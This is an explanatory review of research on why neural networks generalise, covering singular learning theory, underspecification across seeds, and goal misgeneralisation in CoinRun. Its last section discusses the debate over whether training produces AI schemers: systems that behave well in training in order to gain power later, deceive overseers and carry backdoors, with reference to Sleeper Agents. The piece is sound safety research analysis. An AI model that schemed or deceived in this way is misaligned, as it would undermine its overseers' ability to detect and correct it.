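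A small region in weight space can also contain a simple function. Earlier research on modular arithmetic found that networks eventually learn a compact method based on the problem's cyclic structure. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found both flat and sharp networks that generalised perfectly on artificial tasks. It proposes interpreting sharpness by the complexity of the learned function, rather than treating flatness as generally better.

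### Whether the theory explains generalisation

Joar Skalse, who had worked on the comparison of a million trained networks with Bayesian sampling, argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise. A learner's inductive bias depends on its prior over weights and on which function each setting of the weights computes. Watanabe's theorems hold for a very wide range of priors and models, including some that generalise badly, so they can't explain what makes neural networks better.

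The argument depends on distinguishing a low learning coefficient from a simple function. Skalse's example was a model that learns fourth-degree polynomials, in which the constant term is a single weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two weights, and so on up to a product of five weights for x⁴. Skalse claimed that, given one data point at (1, 1), the model would favour x⁴ over simpler functions because more of the model's weights could vary without changing the function.

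That particular claim doesn't hold if c is calculated over a range of inputs. A fourth-degree polynomial has five coefficients, and each adds 1/2 to c, so c is 5/2 for both x⁴ and the constant 1. But a model with a single weight u and the output (1 + u³)x⁴ is enough to establish the general point that a simpler function can have a higher learning coefficient. At u = 0 the output is x⁴, and nearby the squared error is proportional to u⁶, so c is 1/6. At u = −1 the output is always zero, which is a simpler function, and c is 1/2.

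Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, replied by separating two questions. One is how models with more weights than examples can generalise at all, and Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering it. The expected test loss is roughly

L + (c + ν)/n,

where ν measures how much the fit varies between likely weights. The number of weights doesn't appear, so a network with a million weights can generalise from 10,000 examples if c and ν are small.

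The other question is why neural networks in particular generalise on the tasks people give them. Murfet accepted that the theory doesn't answer this, because it doesn't show why these networks should have a low loss, c and ν on such tasks. Skalse agreed with this description of the disagreement. Both thought the theory more promising for understanding abrupt changes during training.

Others replied by trying to show that a low learning coefficient does go with simplicity in neural networks, because simpler functions leave the weights more freedom to vary. If three hidden units are enough to produce the data, a network with four has a spare unit, so its weights can vary in more ways without changing the function. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is made of straight pieces, and when two neighbouring pieces have the same slope, the joint between them can move without changing the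 function.

Skalse thought such a link was likely for neural networks, but replied that it is an extra assumption about the architecture. The first argument also assumes that a small network can describe the task, which is close to the assumption behind Buzaglo and colleagues' small-teacher proof.

### A bound without a fixed input distribution

Singular learning theory usually assumes that all examples come independently from one distribution. In *From SLT to AIT*, a 2025 post written at Goodfire AI, Lucius Bushnaq derived a bound without this assumption. He drew on algorithmic information theory, which studies the lengths of programs, and in particular on Solomonoff induction, an ideal form of Bayesian learning over all computer programs.

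Bushnaq's learner starts with a uniform prior over weights. It predicts each label by averaging over all weight settings, then sees the correct label and updates their probabilities. To state the bound, choose any weight setting w*, and let C(ε) be the number of bits needed to specify it approximately:

C(ε) = log₂(total volume / volume of weights that match w*).

A weight setting matches w* if the log-probabilities it predicts are within ε of those of w* on every possible input. Measuring ε and all losses in bits, after n examples,

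learner's total loss ≤ total loss of w* + nε + C(ε).

The proof uses the matching weights, which make up a fraction 2^(−C(ε)) of the prior. Each of them gives the whole sequence of labels at least 2^(−nε) times the probability that w* gives it. The learner averages over the prior, so it gives the sequence at least 2^(−C(ε)−nε) times the probability that w* does. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

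Suppose w* predicts every label with certainty, C(ε) is 1,000 bits for ε = 0.001, and there are a million examples. The learner's total loss is at most 2,000 bits. It loses more than one bit each time it gives the correct label a probability below one half, so this happens fewer than 2,000 times, whatever the inputs and their order.

The bound covers distribution shift only in a limited sense. If the learner sees many outdoor photographs and then starts receiving indoor ones, the bound allows nearly 2,000 mistakes in a row on the indoor ones. It limits the total only because the learner sees the correct label after every prediction, so it doesn't limit the mistakes of a network whose training ends before the inputs change.

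C(ε) can also be very large. The estimate for Pythia 31M corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits. This estimate may be far too high, but it required similar predictions only on average over a sample of text, whereas Bushnaq's bound requires them on every possible input. Singular learning theory also uses an average, taken over the training distribution. C(ε) may be smaller if developers can rule out some inputs in advance, such as images above a certain brightness.

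Bushnaq left two conjectures unproved. The first is that a learner using computer programs with limited time and memory would predict almost as well as one using neural networks, after allowing for the length of the architecture's description. Bushnaq expects something like this to be true. The second is that the networks would predict almost as well as the programs, which would mean that the networks' prior gives more probability to functions with short programs. This second conjecture is probably false for some architectures, because the bound's definition of a neural network also includes polynomials. Bushnaq tried to prove it for transformers that write out intermediate steps but failed, because the weights that a short program leaves unused can still interfere with the computation.

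## Equal test scores and different behaviour elsewhere, 2019 to 2026

A standard test draws its inputs from the same distribution as the training data. Functions that agree on those inputs get the same score however much they differ on others, and more training data of the same kind can't distinguish them. Trained networks often differ in this way, sometimes only because their training runs used different random seeds. A seed is a number that determines the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

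### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started from the same pretrained model and used the same training examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer.

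On fresh examples from the same collection, called MNLI, every network scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The networks also made many of the same mistakes. Of the 9,815 examples, all 100 networks got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes shortcuts. A network can do well on MNLI by answering "yes" whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. But "the nurse thanked the pilot" doesn't imply "the pilot thanked the nurse". The table shows accuracy on pairs where this word-overlap rule gives the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50%.

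| What makes the rule fail | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swap places | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive sentence | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Small differences between runs can be mostly noise from the choice of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs of the smaller version of BERT on another language task. The networks' test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation of their true accuracies was 0.21 points. This noise can't explain the variation in scores on HANS. With only 100 sentence pairs and independent errors, it would produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points, but the standard deviation of the scores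 on swapped subjects and objects was 17 points.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima that fit the training data equally well, so small random differences determine which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later support from Juneja and colleagues, who found that networks that coped with word overlap lie in separate basins of the loss from those that failed.

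All 100 networks failed on almost all of the passive sentences, so agreement between runs doesn't show that the networks have learned the intended rule.

### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Underspecification is narrower than underdetermination, because the held-out test rules out networks that fit the training examples but fail on similar inputs.

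Underspecification differs from cases where the wrong behaviour scores better on the data. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. Ignoring the marks would have lowered its test score. In an underspecified problem, a network with the intended behaviour would score just as well as the others, but nothing in the training procedure favours it.

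A simple epidemic model shows how this happens. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 per day and D is 10, and also if β is 0.6 per day and D is 2.5. Both settings fit the early case numbers equally well, but at the peak of the epidemic, about 30% of the population is infected at once with the first setting and about 6% with the second.

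D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, all starting from the same pretraining on a much bigger image collection. They tested both sets of networks on distorted copies of the ImageNet test images and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied positions and settings. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

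| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

A network's accuracy on the standard images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the distorted ones. But all the runs shared most of the loss in accuracy. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by an average of 56 points, far more than the typical difference between seeds. The spread between seeds doesn't measure all of the ambiguity, because changing the seed produces only some of the networks that would score equally well, and a bias that all the runs share wouldn't appear in the spread.

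D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times and trained each copy 20 times on each task. The pretraining seed affected the results on HANS too, as McCoy and colleagues had expected. On a task about which person a pronoun refers to, all the networks scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between their answers and the share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. This reliance on stereotypes was almost unrelated to accuracy, so a developer could choose a network with less of it and lose little or no accuracy.

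The medical evidence is more mixed. Ten networks for detecting eye disease varied more on images from a camera type that was absent from training than on the standard test. Two of them estimated risk about equally reliably for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the fifth. D'Amour and colleagues also tested whether the accuracy of ten networks that classified skin conditions varied more between networks than chance would explain on each of four skin types. It did for one skin type, with a p-value of 0.03. This is weak evidence, because if chance explained all the variation, at least one of four independent tests would give a p-value that low about 11% of the time.

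More recent systems show the same pattern. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) covers language models adapted to transcribe speech. Across six runs with different seeds, the word error rate varied by only 0.04 percentage points on clear recordings from the collection used in training, but by 8.57 points on a different collection, Common Voice. Common Voice is harder, which explains part of the difference, but the variation was also larger relative to the average error rate. The standard deviation was 1.1% of the average on the clear recordings, 4.7% on harder recordings from the familiar collection and 18.6% on Common Voice. For a model with 8 billion weights, the ranges were 0.06 points on the clear recordings and 2.66 on Common Voice. That model had only three runs, which tend to give a narrower range than six, so its smaller range on Common Voice isn't good evidence that larger models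 vary less.

Variation between seeds also makes it harder to compare designs. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this variation to a statistical test for claims that one medical imaging model beats another, and finds that such claims then need stronger evidence. If two runs of one design can differ significantly, a significant difference between single runs of two designs doesn't show that one design is better.

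### Two cues that predict the label equally well

A network that recognises ducks by the water behind them has learned a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't the one its developers intended. Shortcuts in real datasets are often more predictive or more common than the intended cue, so it is hard to tell whether a network would still rely on them if the cues were equal in both respects. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, removed this difficulty by using training data in which several cues each predicted the label perfectly.

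Suppose every training image in class 1 shows a red square, every image in class 2 a green ellipse and every image in class 3 a blue triangle. Colour and shape then predict the class equally well. Testing the network on a red triangle shows which cue it uses, because it will choose class 1 if it uses colour and class 3 if it uses shape.

Scimeca and colleagues used colour, size, shape and orientation as cues. The answers of a fully connected network and a vision transformer matched colour nearly 100% of the time and each of the other cues about 33% of the time, as expected from a network that uses only colour. A convolutional network also relied mainly on colour but made some use of the other cues. On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, although none of these fully explained their answers.

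The ranking barely changed when each experiment was repeated from ten different starting points. BERT's handling of swapped subjects and objects, by contrast, varied between runs. The data here were just as ambiguous, but the networks' inductive bias resolved the ambiguity the same way every time.

The preferred cues were also simpler for a network to learn. Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest convolutional network that could fit labels based on each cue. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. For orientation, even 273,000 weights were not enough.

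They argue that networks come to rely on simple cues because solutions that use them fill more of weight space, in line with the simplicity bias that Valle Pérez and colleagues found in random networks. To test this, they trained networks on unambiguous data so that each relied on a chosen cue, then shifted the weights and retrained the networks on the ambiguous data. Networks that had relied on colour returned to it even after large shifts. Those trained on other cues also switched to colour more often as their weights were moved further. The distance needed for this switch mostly followed the order of preference, although shape and size swapped places.

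They also connected pairs of solutions with curves along which every network still fit the ambiguous data. On the curve from a colour-based network to an orientation-based one, the networks used colour until close to the end.

Both results fit the volume explanation, but neither measures volume. The retraining experiment shows where gradient descent goes, and that may depend on more than volume. A curve samples only a tiny part of a space with many thousands of dimensions. A direct test would draw random networks that fit the ambiguous data and count how many use each cue.

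Simplicity bias therefore selects an unintended cue when that cue fits all the training data and is simpler for the network than the intended one. Under a prior that halves a function's probability with each extra bit of complexity, a shortcut 100 bits simpler than the intended rule is 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable, no matter how many training examples both fit.

A few examples that contradict the shortcut can reverse the preference for it. Suppose there are two classes and 10,000 examples, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer on 10 of them. A network could still use the shortcut and memorise the exceptions, but listing those 10 examples takes about 111 bits. The intended rule is now about 2,000 times more probable than the shortcut with its list. This assumes that the exceptions have no simple pattern and that training follows the prior.

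### The agent that runs past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used the video game CoinRun to test how much data it takes to remove such an ambiguity. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a reward. The agent in CoinRun starts at the left of each level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going to the coin and going right were equally successful.

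When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent remains capable in a new setting but behaves as if it were pursuing a different reward.

The wall at the end of each level was another source of ambiguity, besides the coin's position. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. Yet the agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward, had resolved the same ambiguity differently, giving its highest estimates next to the wall whether or not there was a coin.

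The agent's success rate doesn't show much of this, because an agent that always heads right often hits the coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with randomly placed coins, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels, where going right no longer earned as much reward as going to the coin. Randomising 2% of the levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end, and larger shares reduced it further. Even 2% may be a large number of examples, since the replication used 100,000 training levels, and 2% of that would be 2,000.

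The extra examples don't always need to cover every situation the agent will meet. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each training level were enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. But in a maze game with cheese as the reward, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over a fairly large region before the agent stopped heading for the top right corner. There is no general figure for how much variation is enough.

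Two more of their experiments suggest what makes an agent likely to learn an unintended rule. In one maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. Offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time, again following colour rather than shape. In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys became plentiful, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all, though half were useless. Even in training, collecting keys was an imperfect substitute for opening chests, but it gave the agent a more frequent target.

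### Copying mistakes in the labels

Even when the kinds of input don't change, an average score can hide a large failure on one of them. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained a network to sort CIFAR-10 images into animals and objects, with 30% of the training cats mislabelled as objects. The labels never identified cats as a separate group. The network fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects. The mislabelling barely affected how it classified other animals.

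Cats make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so these mistakes add only about 3 percentage points to the overall error. A network that misclassified 3% of the images in every class would have the same score, but on images of cats alone, the first network would be wrong 30% of the time and the second 3%.

A test set with the same labelling mistakes would make the problem even harder to detect. The intended solution, which labels every cat as an animal, would be marked wrong on 30% of the cats. If the network's mistakes are independent of those in the test labels, it would be marked wrong on 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of them. Over the whole test set, the two error rates would be 3% and 4.2%.

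A network could also have fit the training data by memorising the mislabelled cats and getting every new cat right. Nakkiran and Bansal propose a rule for when networks instead reproduce a pattern in the labels. If a certain kind of network could learn to recognise a group of inputs when given labels for it, then a network of that kind trained on any other task will give the group roughly the same mix of labels as in the training data. An AlexNet trained on ImageNet got only 56.5% of test images right, but it could tell dogs from other things. Terriers are 22.4% of the dogs in ImageNet, and the network called 20.9% of dogs terriers, though it often chose the wrong dogs.

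The rule also explains two cases in which the cat experiment failed. A fully connected network can't distinguish cats from dogs well enough to treat them differently, and a network whose training is stopped early hasn't fit the wrong labels. Nakkiran and Bansal proved the rule only for a method that copies the label of the most similar training example. For neural networks it remains a conjecture with experimental support.

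Harel and colleagues proved something similar for typical networks, but their tightest result was for noise unrelated to the input. In the cat experiment, the noise affects only one group, and the network's mistakes also depend on the group.

### Language models with the same loss

Language models learn to predict the next word of a text, and their test loss measures how well they do this on average. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that a low test loss can't explain some of the abilities people value in them, because models with equal loss can behave very differently. The paper discusses three properties that are *non-identifiable*, the statistical term for properties that even unlimited data can't determine.

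Models with the same loss can differ in how they extend a rule to new kinds of prompt. Suppose every training text consists of some a's followed by the same number of b's, so no prompt in training starts with b. Given such a prompt, one model might still produce equal numbers of the two letters and another might not, though both could have the lowest possible loss. Very rare prompts also have almost no effect on the loss. If one word in a billion follows a certain kind of prompt, and two models' losses differ by 20 bits only on those words, their average losses differ by 0.00000002 bits per word.

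Reizinger and colleagues argue that models with nearly equal loss can also differ in their ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning.

Lastly, models with equal test scores can respond differently to further training. This is true even of two models that compute exactly the same function, such as the small ReLU network with weights (1, 1) and the same network with weights (10, 0.1). After the same small step of gradient descent on a new example, the output changes about 50 times as much with the second pair of weights. The two transformers that had learned addition modulo 67 also responded differently to further training, although both had answered every test question correctly.

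Larger models may differ less from run to run, at least on ordinary text. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much the predictions of language models with different seeds differed during training. The predictions quickly became more alike and then diverged. Those of the larger models later slowly converged again, but those of the smaller models never did. Even so, predictions matched less well for rare words than for common ones. An average over ordinary text also can't show whether models agree on very rare prompts.

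### Keeping several candidates

When many networks have equal test scores, a developer can keep several and use a little extra data to choose between them. In the oatmeal example, labels for the two missing bowls would show which of the four hypotheses was right. If each new label eliminated half of the remaining candidates, seven labels would be enough to narrow 100 candidates to one.

The new labels are useful only for inputs where the candidates disagree. A developer can find these inputs without labels by comparing the networks' answers. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, pairs of ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 16% of ImageNet test images and 51% of ObjectNet images. For the BERT networks, 100 labelled sentence pairs with swapped subjects and objects would easily distinguish the best network, with 66% accuracy, from an average one, with 19%.

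The network that scores best on one such test won't necessarily do well on others. D'Amour and colleagues found that BERT's results on different tests were mostly weakly correlated. A network with a high overall score on HANS was not noticeably more likely to handle spelling mistakes well.

Selection also fails if none of the candidates behaves as intended. The best of the 100 BERT networks scored only 4% on passive sentences, and changing the seed hardly affected the preference for colour. Training several networks together can produce more varied candidates, if all must fit the labelled examples but are rewarded for disagreeing on unlabelled inputs from the new setting. One network might then use colour and another shape, and labelling a few of those inputs would show which was right. But networks can disagree in many ways, most of them unrelated to the intended solution.

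There is some evidence that unlabelled experience can help. *CoinRun* describes an agent, trained with the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, that continued to learn on levels with randomly placed coins without any information about rewards there. It reportedly generalised to the intended goal. However, this result comes from a single game, and the agent had access to the new kind of level before its test.

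Methods that look for disagreement can miss an ambiguity that every candidate resolves in the same way. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) describes this problem in language models that write code, where the ambiguity was in the prompt rather than the training data. When a task description left out necessary details, the models often settled on one interpretation. In one benchmark, a model's ten programs for the same task had no detectable difference in behaviour for between 50.3% and 73.0% of the ambiguous tasks, depending on the model.

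## Counting arguments about the goals of trained systems, 2023 to 2026

In CoinRun's training levels, an agent that moved to the right earned the same reward as one that went to the coin. For a more capable system, many more goals might lead to the same good behaviour in training. Some AI safety researchers argue that because most of those goals are unintended, developers should take seriously the possibility that a system will learn one of them.

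The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith developed this argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He defines a *schemer* as an AI system that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or for other AI systems.

### From many goals to a prediction

Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins during an episode, a stretch of activity that they score as a unit. Carlsmith describes four kinds of system that would earn a high reward:

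- A *training saint* has the intended goal of collecting coins in the episode.
- A reward-seeker has the goal of getting the reward itself.
- A misgeneralised system has some other goal that closely matches coin collecting in training, as going right did in CoinRun.
- A schemer has a goal that extends beyond the episode, and collects coins now so that training will leave this goal alone.

Non-schemers need fairly specific goals to get a high reward in training, whereas almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, provided that good behaviour in training really does protect the goal. In this sense, more possible schemers than non-schemers would get a high reward, so, other things being equal, training should produce a schemer.

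In what Carlsmith calls the strict version of the argument, training is equally likely to produce any individual system that earns a high reward, so it usually produces the most numerous kind. Carlsmith doubts that these systems are all equally likely. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still eat at a Mexican restaurant because he prefers the food, and training may likewise be biased towards one kind of system.

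Carlsmith puts more weight on a "hazy" version of the argument, which he admits is informal and unprincipled. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial probability unless there is a strong reason to think that training avoids it. By contrast, we need no special reason to dismiss the idea that a system behaves well in training so that its developers get pay rises, because so few goals would lead to that.

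*Scheming AIs* puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a system that is somewhat more capable than humans, pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation. The estimate assumes that developers train the system with standard methods on varied, long real-world tasks.

Even if schemer-like goals vastly outnumber other goals, the imbalance might not matter much. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome this ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million steps.

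But those steps help only if something in training distinguishes schemers from other systems. If training filters systems the way examples filter hypotheses, and schemers make a mistake on one example in 100 that non-schemers get right, about 6,900 examples would cancel a 2¹⁰⁰-to-1 ratio of schemers to non-schemers. Carlsmith thinks schemers might do worse in training, because scheming takes extra reasoning that could otherwise go towards the task.

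### The same reasoning predicts overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) applies the same reasoning to ordinary generalisation. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. On this reasoning, there are more possible networks that overfit than generalise, so training should produce one that overfits.

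Belrose and Pope illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. Among all the functions that fit the 992 examples, the share that gets more than half of the other pairs right is about one in 10 to the power of 185 million. Yet networks trained on this problem generalise to new pairs.

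They blame the *principle of indifference*, which gives every possibility equal probability when there is no known reason to favour one. Its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we gave every orientation of a die equal probability, we would predict that dice sometimes come to rest on a corner. If we give Carlsmith's four kinds of trained system equal probability, the probability of scheming is 25%, but if we give every individual goal equal probability, it is nearly 100%.

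Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, compared with Carlsmith's estimate of 25%. They apply the same objection to the hazy version of the counting argument. There also seem to be many ways for a network to overfit, but researchers who gave overfitting substantial weight were wrong.

Carlsmith replied in a comment on the essay that counting arguments can be reasonable even when their conclusions are wrong. In his example, a town has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, so with no other information, a Chinese restaurant is a good guess for where Bob ate. The town also has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, so the same reasoning would favour the cinema as a guess for what Bob did last week. Learning that he played golf instead should not make anyone confident that he avoided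 Chinese food.

Carlsmith also asked what should replace indifference. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and there is no other evidence, it seems sensible to spread suspicion widely, even though nobody designed the situation to be random, as people design dice to be.

The analogy with Bob's one game of golf understates the evidence against counting. Networks generalise on a vast range of tasks, so weighting all solutions equally has repeatedly given wrong predictions and deserves little trust as a guide to what training produces. But these failures show only that training strongly favours some solutions over others, not whether it favours schemers or non-schemers. Carlsmith accepts that direct evidence that training disfavours schemers could quickly outweigh the counting argument.

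### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, who had presented a version of the counting argument in 2022, replied that Belrose and Pope were wrong to count functions. He argued that the right things to count are the ways of implementing functions, such as programs or settings of a network's weights.

Suppose a computer reads an endless string of random bits as its program. A rule that needs 100 particular bits and ignores the rest has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Suppose a lookup table of the training data needs 200 particular bits, followed by 1,000 bits that set its answers on new inputs. Each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible tables has a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰⁰, so together they have a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰. The rule is therefore 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable as all the tables combined, although counting each function equally would make the tables 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable as the rule.

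Surplus units favour small teachers in this way in the proof by Buzaglo and colleagues. The calculation predicts generalisation, so Belrose and Pope's comparison with overfitting isn't evidence against it.

Hubinger then applied the same method to goals, assuming that an intended system and a scheming one need equally long programs to model the world and search for good actions, and so differ only in their goals. Specifying the intended goal takes *a* bits, and ensuring that a goal is long-term takes *l* bits. A further *b* bits specify which long-term goal it is, but any choice of these bits leads to scheming. The schemers therefore have a total probability proportional to 2⁻ˡ, compared with 2⁻ᵃ for the intended goal, so scheming is more probable if *l* is less than *a*.

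For example, let *a* be 30, *l* be 20 and *b* be 15. Each long-term goal takes 35 bits, so it is 32 times less probable than the intended goal. But there are 32,768 long-term goals, so together they are 1,024 times as probable as the intended one.

The result depends on assuming that a schemer and a model with the intended goal need the same number of bits for everything except the goal. A schemer also has to work out when to cooperate and when to stop. If this takes 10 extra bits, scheming's advantage in the example disappears, and if it takes 20, the intended goal becomes 1,024 times as probable as scheming.

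Hubinger sees the absence of overfitting as a reason to expect deception. If training favours simple strategies that account for a lot of data, it may favour scheming, which could be one. Hubinger would worry much less about networks that tended to memorise, though they would also be less capable.

Belrose objected that this measure isn't indifferent, because it makes short programs exponentially more probable. Hubinger answered that every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the preference for short programs follows from this. They are describing the same measure, so their main disagreement is about whether it resembles the bias of real networks. Belrose thinks that an idealised learner over all programs has almost nothing to do with deep learning. Hubinger considers it a reasonable first approximation, because networks don't generally overfit.

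The experiments on random weights partly support Hubinger's approximation, because small networks favour functions with short descriptions, some of them at close to the exponential rate. But the experiments measured the complexity of small tables of outputs. They don't show that a large network stores its goal separately from its other abilities, or that each extra bit needed to describe the goal halves its probability.

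### A measure that nobody has calculated

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, used counting arguments in two earlier papers on power-seeking but now rejects them as evidence about trained networks. In a 2024 memo, Turner agreed with Belrose and Pope that the number of functions with some property does not predict what training will produce. Turner wrote that counting weight settings would be more appropriate, but that nobody knows what volume of weight space leads to scheming. Turner considers counting abstract programs even less relevant than counting functions. Until someone produces a better argument, Turner sees almost no evidence here for scheming.

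Hubinger agrees that researchers don't understand weight space well enough to make the calculation, but the two disagree on whether the idealised calculation is informative in the meantime.

The conclusion changes with the choice of measure:

| What has equal weight | Prediction about overfitting | Prediction about goals |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output functions | Nearly every fitting network fails on new inputs | Nearly every fitting network acts arbitrarily in new situations |
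| Bits of a random program | Short rules beat lookup tables | Scheming beats the intended goal if *l* is less than *a* |
| Individual high-reward goals | None | Nearly every system schemes |
| Carlsmith's four kinds of system | None | 25% of systems scheme |
| Volume of weights under the initialisation | Typical networks often generalise, depending on the task and architecture | Unknown |

Giving equal weight to every function that fits the training data doesn't predict scheming, because a schemer acts competently in new situations and hardly any of those functions do. The counting argument for scheming therefore needs a weighting that favours coherent behaviour, and such a weighting may also favour the intended goal.

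After this exchange, it still holds that the conclusion of a counting argument depends on the measure used, and that nobody has calculated the relevant measure for goals. Researchers can sample random networks by guess and check only when the training set is tiny, and a network small enough to sample this way could not understand its own situation. Even if they could sample suitable networks, they would need a way to recognise the schemers, which by definition behave well when that helps them gain power.

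Experiments on trained models can show which solution training reaches, as with emergent misalignment, where training on narrow data leads to harmful behaviour elsewhere. Hubinger cited the Sleeper Agents experiments, in which researchers trained language models to contain a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Further training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. One respondent pointed out that the researchers had put the backdoor there themselves. Hubinger agreed that the results did not show deception arising naturally, and that calling them a disproof of the opposing view may have been too strong. The results are evidence about whether training removes scheming once it exists, but provide little evidence about how often it would arise.

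The participants also disagree less than the estimates of 25% and 0.1% suggest. Turner's memo covers models that learn to predict text and then receive light training from human feedback, and excludes systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. Carlsmith's estimate is about goal-directed systems trained on long tasks. Hubinger, like Turner, considers deception unlikely in models that have only learned to predict text.

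### From good test scores to intended goals

Belrose and Pope argue from the success of deep learning that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise as people want. Its success is strong evidence of this for inputs like those in training. An ordinary test on new inputs of this kind detects an overfitted network, but it does not detect a schemer and can miss a system that has learned some other unintended goal.

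The curve R(e) gives the share of fitting solutions with error at most e. Low test error shows that training reaches the low-error end of this curve for one evaluation measure. A claim about goals needs a measure that includes situations where the candidate goals lead to different actions. HANS served this purpose for the 100 copies of BERT, which had nearly equal test scores but differed greatly on HANS.

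Belrose and Pope also cite work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that good performance in one setting predicts good performance in others across many tasks. This is evidence about distribution shift, but it concerns average accuracy. If a system behaved differently only in the rare situations where it could gain power, its average accuracy would barely change in any of these settings.

Carlsmith asked Belrose and Pope to name the property that makes training avoid both overfitting and scheming. Similar behaviour in training and testing can't be that property, because a schemer pursues the same goal in both.

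Their essay suggests some possible reasons why training might not produce schemers. Networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when subtle cues show that it could succeed. Deep networks also behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which could not easily carry out the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to need.

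These arguments are better than the comparison with overfitting because they concern which solutions training tends to produce. But they also seem to apply to abilities that language models already have, such as giving a completely different answer when one word in a question changes, or carrying out long chains of reasoning by writing down intermediate steps.

Belrose and Pope also have a more philosophical objection to counting goals. They see a goal as a description of patterns in behaviour. They doubt that training would produce a separate "goal slot" that could hold any goal, because a network with one would have to store information that is useless for its present task. Carlsmith replied that people do act on explicit goals. Someone may buy a flight to New York because they plan to go there, and a sufficiently strategic AI system could act on a goal in the same way.

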